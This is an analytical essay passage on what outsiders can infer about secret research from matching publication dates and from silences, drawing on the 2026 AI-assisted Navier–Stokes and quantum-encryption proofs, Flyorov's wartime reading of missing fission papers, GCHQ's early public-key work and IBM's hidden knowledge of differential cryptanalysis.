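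Buckmaster was suspicious for two reasons. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to make solutions of the equations blow up with a smooth force, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would arrive at that approach within days. He and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. He says he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer.

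But he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, and added that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

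A day later the company went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August but not most of the year's drafts, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. By November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was saying an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, but no outsider has tested this.

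The choice of method is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests. The outside force is part of options C and D in Clay's statement, though Scientific American calls it an often-ignored part. OpenAI says it gave each option to separate groups of agents, so some agents were looking for a forced blow-up from the start. The agents could also read a saved copy of the internet that included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

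Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. A common source would explain this without a leak, but doesn't rule one out. OpenAI's Euler proof uses totally different means, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

Even on OpenAI's account, its proof wasn't independent in the sense used here, because the company had heard a rumour that the other team had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The team had solved neither. On 6 September, OpenAI still believed the team had a Navier–Stokes proof and offered to recognise their priority for it.

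OpenAI's staff may have known more than the rumour by then. Bubeck says Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on Wednesday, 2 September, and Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician there the next day. The agents were still searching at the time. Buckmaster's message confirmed that the pair had a result they were confident in, but didn't name the problem.

The dispute over credit is a separate matter. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, then asked Buckmaster why he would ruin his own career by going public. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, and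 he apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. TNW could not verify either account of the calls.

### Where the proofs stand

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and found that they don't match. In one lemma the written argument needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. The Lean check therefore shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is correct, though Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong.

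According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, GPT-6 Astra, which did the Lean work, may have done some new mathematics in those 17 hours instead of only translating. The Lean check then can't establish that the written argument was complete by 6 September.

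The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Before the end of the month, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) had already used OpenAI's solution to show, in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, how to build a blow-up near any given smooth flow.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also kept working, and on 20 November they posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They didn't release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so other mathematicians could not yet check the proof fully. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they have also written, with Matei Coiculescu, a readable proof of the unforced Euler blow-up, checked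 in Lean. OpenAI had the stronger result on both equations in September, but within eleven weeks that was no longer good evidence of a lasting lead.

### The two encryption proofs

The two proofs about unclonable encryption make a cleaner comparison because no one involved accuses anyone else of wrongdoing. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted theirs to arXiv at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026, and Seyoon Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew of the other, according to *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an account by Ananth's university, UCSB.

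The same talk prompted both announcements. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai heard the question raised in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams then gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released model. Ragavan steered the model himself, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA that has AI models propose and criticise solutions.

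Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students, discovered the overlap. His friend Ragavan had sent him a draft, and that same day Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth. Lin put the teams in touch before either paper was public. Neither account gives the hour of his message. If it came before Ragavan submitted, it may be why Ragavan submitted that afternoon. Ragavan's proof already existed, so the message would affect the gap between the papers but not the independence of his work.

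### Scoring the usual inference

Only one of these four teams had been working on its result for months. People tend to assume that both teams have when two publish a hard result within hours of each other.

| Team | Time from start to publication | "Months of work"? |
|---|---|---|
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | Most of a year | Right |
| OpenAI | 7 days | Wrong |
| Ananth and Sahai | Apparently under 23 days | Wrong |
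| Ragavan | About two weeks | Wrong, unless his failed attempt a couple of years earlier counts |

Ragavan's figure comes from Ragavan himself, who told Scientific American, "It's like two weeks and a day since this idea even formed." The figure for Ananth and Sahai is based on the assumption that they hadn't worked on the problem before the July talk.

Subtracting the minimum production time from the second team's publication date works better, but only if the minimum is right. An outsider who assumed that solving a 90-year-old problem takes at least six months would have concluded that OpenAI started by early March. OpenAI actually spent 105 hours searching and checking, which puts the latest possible start at 4 September, only three days after the true start. But nobody outside the company could have known that figure.

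Ragavan began between the beginning of July and about 21 July. The earlier date is based on the talk, and the later one would have left him time for a few two-hour sessions and a day of tidying up.

The usual inference can also be right. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Hours later the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Masullo had shown his work to other mathematicians months before. Experts are still reading the draft. If it holds up, Alpöge's announcement will have prompted the release of work that Masullo had kept from the public for months.

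### How agents shorten the work

Mathematicians searching for a proof spend much of their time trying one approach, seeing it fail and trying another. These attempts are mostly independent, so many agents can make them at once.

OpenAI's Euler proof took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take two and a half years to work that long. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but running many agents in parallel can fit a long search into two days.

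Some of the work still had to be done in sequence. OpenAI's team saw the Euler proof before it decided to focus on Navier–Stokes. It then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler proof to work from, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. If the Euler agents started on the first day, this final stage took at most 38 hours. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents.

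People chose the problems and moved the agents around, but Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If that is right, the minimum now depends only on the model and the budget, not on having an expert. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the output from all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, so its share would be $6.5 million.

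Unreleased models therefore add a new source of error to outsiders' estimates of when a project began. Outsiders can estimate how fast a team could work with public models, but if the lab used a better one, their estimate of the project's minimum duration will be too long, and the start date they calculate from it will be too early.

Agents have done less to speed up the writing. The pair had a verified proof on 22 August and worked around the clock for the next two weeks to make it readable, but were still not happy with the result. For a team that wants people to understand its proof, the disclosure lag may now be longer than the search.

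Fast agents also make rumours more powerful. A response release used to require a nearly finished result, but OpenAI began with no proof on 1 September and published one a week later. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone else's agents to find it. He asks whether the same is now true of mathematics, so that news of an unpublished solution could lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first.

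The answer probably depends on the problem, since OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems that week and announced a solution to only one.

### What a shared model does to independence

The two encryption teams knew nothing about each other, so their results are independent in that sense. But both papers credit the same model with the central ideas, so to some extent the results share a source.

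The shared model makes the timing less surprising. Researchers have worked on the modern version of the problem since 2019, or for about 1,800 working days. If two teams each solved it on a random one of those days, the chance that they finished on the same day would be about one in 1,800. But if the problem only became practical to solve once the model was out, and both teams took it up after the same talk, they might have finished at any time in the same two weeks. That is ten working days, so the chance of a shared day is about one in ten. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap. If he could solve the problem with ChatGPT, he said, "everybody has access to it".

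Two proofs from one model are also weaker confirmation than two proofs from people working independently, because the model could make the same mistake twice. We can also infer less from them about how hard the problem was. A problem that two people solve in different ways was probably within reach of the field, but one that both solve with the same model may have been within reach only of that model.

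A model can also carry ideas from one group to another without anyone noticing. Just before Ananth posted his paper, he remembered seeing the model's construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent, a quantum cryptographer at the University of Ottawa, and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier in the year. The new contribution was the proof that it was secure enough. Ananth recognised the scheme because it was in print. If a model had picked up an idea from another user's unpublished drafts, only that user could have recognised it, so the question about the Codex sessions matters beyond this dispute.

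Researchers could partly test for this by giving the same model the problem many times, without hints, and seeing how often it uses the same approach. If it nearly always does, two teams whose papers match may simply have asked it the same question.

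## What can be inferred when a group stops publishing?

When a team stops publishing, outsiders have only a gap to interpret, without the two dates they could compare if two teams had published matching results. The gap is evidence of secret work if the team would otherwise have published and other causes of the silence are less likely.

A lab's silence is stronger evidence of secret work if the lab would otherwise have kept publishing. Suppose labs stop publishing on a subject 90% of the time when they have made it secret, and 30% of the time when they haven't. By Bayes' rule, the silence then triples the odds of secret work. An organisation that never publishes anything is silent 100% of the time in both cases, so its silence doesn't change the odds.

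Short gaps also happen by chance. If a lab publishes an average of *r* papers a month on a subject, at random times, the chance that it publishes none in *t* months is *e*^(−*rt*). A lab that averages one a month has a 5% chance of a three-month gap and a 0.2% chance of a six-month gap. If it averages one every four months, a six-month gap has a 22% chance and means very little.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

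In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split, releasing energy, without being struck by anything. During the war he served as an air force lieutenant and followed uranium research when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign papers on uranium, which had been published regularly before the war, had stopped appearing. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear programme.

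He was right that American physicists were hiding their results. Weart describes how this came about in *Scientists with a secret*. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to hold back their results on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi at first rejected the idea. The plan failed in April, when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris decided to publish, partly because they thought rivals would overtake them if they didn't. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee of physicists controlled what Americans published on the subject.

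Flyorov's inference was good because physicists had been reluctant to stop publishing. For more than a year, Szilard had tried and failed to stop them, even with a world war coming. They were also unlikely to have lost interest, since in February 1939 Fermi had told Joliot he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was trying to understand fission.

The best alternative explanation was that the physicists had moved to other war work. Soviet nuclear physics research stopped in 1941 for that reason, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. An American who then noticed the lack of Soviet papers and reasoned as Flyorov did would have been wrong. But the United States didn't enter the war until December 1941, about eighteen months after Breit's censorship began, so war work is a weaker explanation for the lack of American papers.

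The silence was also incomplete. The *Physical Review* printed an important American result on fission on 15 June 1940, 22 months before Flyorov's letter. A bibliography reproduced by the bookseller Ptak (2015) lists a 1941 paper on splitting uranium with alpha particles, and German papers on fission as late as 1943. Linda Hall Library says Flyorov found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, but Breit's committee let harmless papers through, so he probably saw a sharp fall in the number of papers rather than none at all.

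In another post, Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, as saying that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's 1940 discovery of a new kind of nuclear decay helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb. The remark comes third-hand, through a book by Herbert York. If it is accurate, the lack of response was better evidence than a general shortage of papers, because other laboratories would normally check such a discovery.

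### What Flyorov couldn't tell from the silence

Flyorov couldn't tell from the missing papers when a bomb project had begun. American physicists started the censorship themselves, while the government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing, so anyone who assumed that a large weapons programme began when the papers stopped would have dated it too early.

He couldn't tell how far anyone had got, either. German scientists had also been withholding fission research since September 1939, but they made a serious mistake that the Americans avoided. The kind of nuclear reactor they wanted needs a material to slow its neutrons, and in 1940 German experiments wrongly suggested that carbon would absorb too many of them. The Germans turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's absorption correctly that spring,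 and Columbia University had persuaded Fermi to keep the figure secret.

A reader of the journals could not learn the methods either. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. This was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

Soviet spies supplied information that the journals couldn't. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, later passed on the implosion method of detonating one. So seven months before Flyorov wrote his letter, the Soviet government already had better evidence than his, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter alone would have made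 a difference.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Historians can measure some private leads in cryptography because organisations later released dated reports. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had one in *public-key cryptography*. In a public-key system, the receiver gives everyone a key for scrambling messages and keeps a different one for unscrambling them, so the sender and receiver no longer have to share a secret key beforehand.

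Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly proposed public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with a practical method, RSA. In December 1997 GCHQ began releasing papers to show that its own mathematicians had done much of this first. James Ellis, who had the original idea at GCHQ, gives the dates in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

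| Idea | GCHQ report | Public paper | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | None | October 1977 | None |

The two RSA results are almost certainly the same. In the method devised by Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into the remainder when *M*^*N* is divided by *N*, and unscrambling it depends on knowing the primes. In RSA the sender raises *M* to a power *e* that the receiver can choose, so Cocks's method is the special case in which *e* equals *N*.

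The three-month lead in the third row is a minimum. According to Ellis, Malcolm Williamson thought of the key exchange much earlier than he wrote it up. He had the idea after another scheme that he reported in January 1974, so his lead over Diffie and Hellman was between three months and about two years and ten months.

GCHQ's lead over the public therefore varied from idea to idea. It was more than six years ahead on one idea and behind on the knapsack scheme, though that scheme turned out to be weak. How long GCHQ kept a secret is a poor guide to its lead, because it hid Cocks's method for 24 years but was ahead of the public for little more than three of them.

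### Could outsiders have guessed?

Outsiders couldn't have inferred GCHQ's work from a gap in its publications, because the agency had never published its cryptography. There was also no large project to detect, since Clifford Cocks found his method in one evening, within six weeks of joining. He says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that GCHQ shared the method with allied agencies but decided it was too expensive to use. Outsiders therefore had no product to examine.

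Some researchers outside GCHQ heard rumours of its secret work on public-key cryptography. Cocks recalls that academics he worked with used to ask him about it. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Diffie met Ellis in 1982, and Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but otherwise kept the secret. The remark implied that GCHQ had found something similar, but didn't show what it had found or when.

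The dates come from GCHQ, which had an interest in claiming priority. But Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed the claims, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted them too. Ellis's admission that GCHQ had missed the knapsack scheme also makes his account more credible. Later summaries are less careful with the dates, and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* puts all the GCHQ work in 1973.

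### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the United States adopted it as a national standard in 1977. Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team already knew of a powerful method for breaking ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*.

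The attacker arranges for a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines each message with the secret key *k* using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *a* and *b* are corresponding parts of the two messages, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing it. The difference then passes through lookup tables called *S-boxes*, which produce some output differences more often than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key. IBM chose S-boxes that kept the patterns weak. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs could give the same output difference, so the best public attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages.

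Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. IBM was therefore about sixteen years ahead of the public. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) say the secret lasted eighteen years, but they count until Coppersmith admitted that IBM had known the method.

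IBM decided to keep the method secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which feared losing an advantage over other countries. SolarSPELL, an educational library, makes the stronger claim in its article on DES that the NSA asked IBM for secrecy, citing the journalist Steven Levy. Coppersmith's account shows that the NSA knew of the method by the time of those discussions, but not when it first learned of it.

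Unlike GCHQ's secrecy, IBM's was visible, because the complete cipher was public but the reasons for its design weren't. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that would let somebody break it, but IBM was actually hiding how it had made the cipher stronger.

The S-boxes were a better clue. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, and that its S-boxes resisted their attack far better than random ones. This strongly suggested that the designers had known about the attack. But outsiders could make that comparison only after discovering the attack themselves, so they couldn't use it to detect IBM's lead before they had caught up.

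Even then, Biham and Shamir couldn't tell what else IBM knew. They asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack his team had found, and he refused to answer.

### Do separated groups make the same discoveries?

GCHQ and the academic cryptographers mostly found the same things, but evidence from larger groups suggests that this isn't normal. Outsiders therefore may not get a fair idea of private work by assuming it resembles public work but is a few years ahead.

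Clancy's evidence that scientists' research topics drifted apart during the First World War comes from Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018). They found that the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85% after the war began. They also translated paper titles into English and compared each with the five most similar titles from various groups of countries. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. That similarity to German and allied papers fell every year of the war. The drift stopped when journals began circulating again, but the two sides didn't fully converge.

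Titles show what scientists worked on, but not whether they reached the same results. Some of the drift may also have come from the war itself, if each side turned to its own military problems.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), also summarised by Clancy, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built up a group in Moscow from the 1930s that did important work in probability. American mathematicians did much less in the fields this group developed than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stumped by a problem for twenty years, and nobody he had asked in America could help. When contact resumed around 1990, he asked a Soviet mathematician about it. Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

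Americans then began citing Soviet papers much more often. But the number of mathematics papers and the citations they received didn't change much overall. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides had found them.

He also estimates how long it might take someone else to make the same discovery. If there is a 2–3% chance of this each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, the chance that nobody will have found it falls to 12%. An outsider can therefore more safely guess that a lab has reached an obvious goal than that it has found a particular clever method.

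When an AI lab stops publishing, its staff can still read everything the public can. Szilard saw this advantage in 1939, arguing that if Columbia stayed silent while Joliot kept publishing, Columbia would know Joliot's results but Joliot would not know Columbia's. Public knowledge is therefore a rough minimum for what a lab could know, though staff don't read everything. Cocks, for example, learned that others had rediscovered his method only when he happened to read about it in *Scientific American*. Outsiders have no similar way to work out a maximum, and a lab may have gone in a direction that nobody outside is following.

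### Are AI labs going silent?

AI companies have become more secretive about how they build their models. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out details of how the model was built, and DeepMind reportedly placed an embargo on research papers in 2025. But the companies still publish a great deal. In 2026, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof. The companies are most open about what their models can do and least open about how they train them.

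A company may withhold some papers while still publishing harmless ones, as happened under Breit's censorship. Its total number of papers could then stay level or even rise while its papers on training methods disappeared. An outsider should therefore count papers on one subject at a time and compare them with what the same group used to publish.

The shape of a decline also helps distinguish a delay from a ban. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and publishes them immediately, but on 1 April starts holding each new paper for six months. It would publish nothing until October and then return to ten a month, although its research never slowed down. If it permanently blocked half of its new papers instead, it would publish five a month from April onwards. An outsider looking in July might mistake the delay for a complete halt.

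Besides commercial secrecy, a long decline in AI papers could mean that the researchers moved to product work, left the company, or gave up on the idea. Each of these causes would leave different signs.

| Cause | What outsiders might also see |
|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Staff describe new restrictions, and products improve without an explanation |
| Product work | The authors stay, but the company advertises new features instead of publishing papers |
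| Departures | The authors' names appear on work from other companies or universities |
| An abandoned idea | The authors publish on something else, and rival groups lose interest too |

Commercial secrecy is the most likely reason that groups stop publishing the methods used to train leading models. Competition seems to have motivated both OpenAI's and DeepMind's restrictions on publishing, and these methods are too important to the companies for all of them to have lost interest.

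When a group stops publishing research that is further from its lab's main products, it is more likely that researchers left or abandoned the idea. Noam Brown and Alexander Wei, for example, worked on Meta's Diplomacy-playing program before they joined OpenAI. If Meta published less about such games after they left, that would be poor evidence of a secret Diplomacy project.

A move to product work is the reason for silence that is hardest to tell apart from secrecy, and the two often go together. A team may spend a year making a known method cheaper and more reliable, and keep those improvements secret, without discovering anything new. Its private lead could shrink during that year if researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods.

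Even good evidence of secrecy shows at most that the company thinks the work is worth hiding, not that the work is valuable. GCHQ hid Cocks's method for 24 years even though it had decided the method was too expensive to use.

Silence also becomes less informative once it is routine. When OpenAI left out GPT-4's size in 2023, outsiders learned that its policy had changed. If a company now leaves out the size of its next model, outsiders learn almost nothing, because it would probably do so whether the design was new or much like the last one. They would learn more if a company that still publishes detailed test results stopped.
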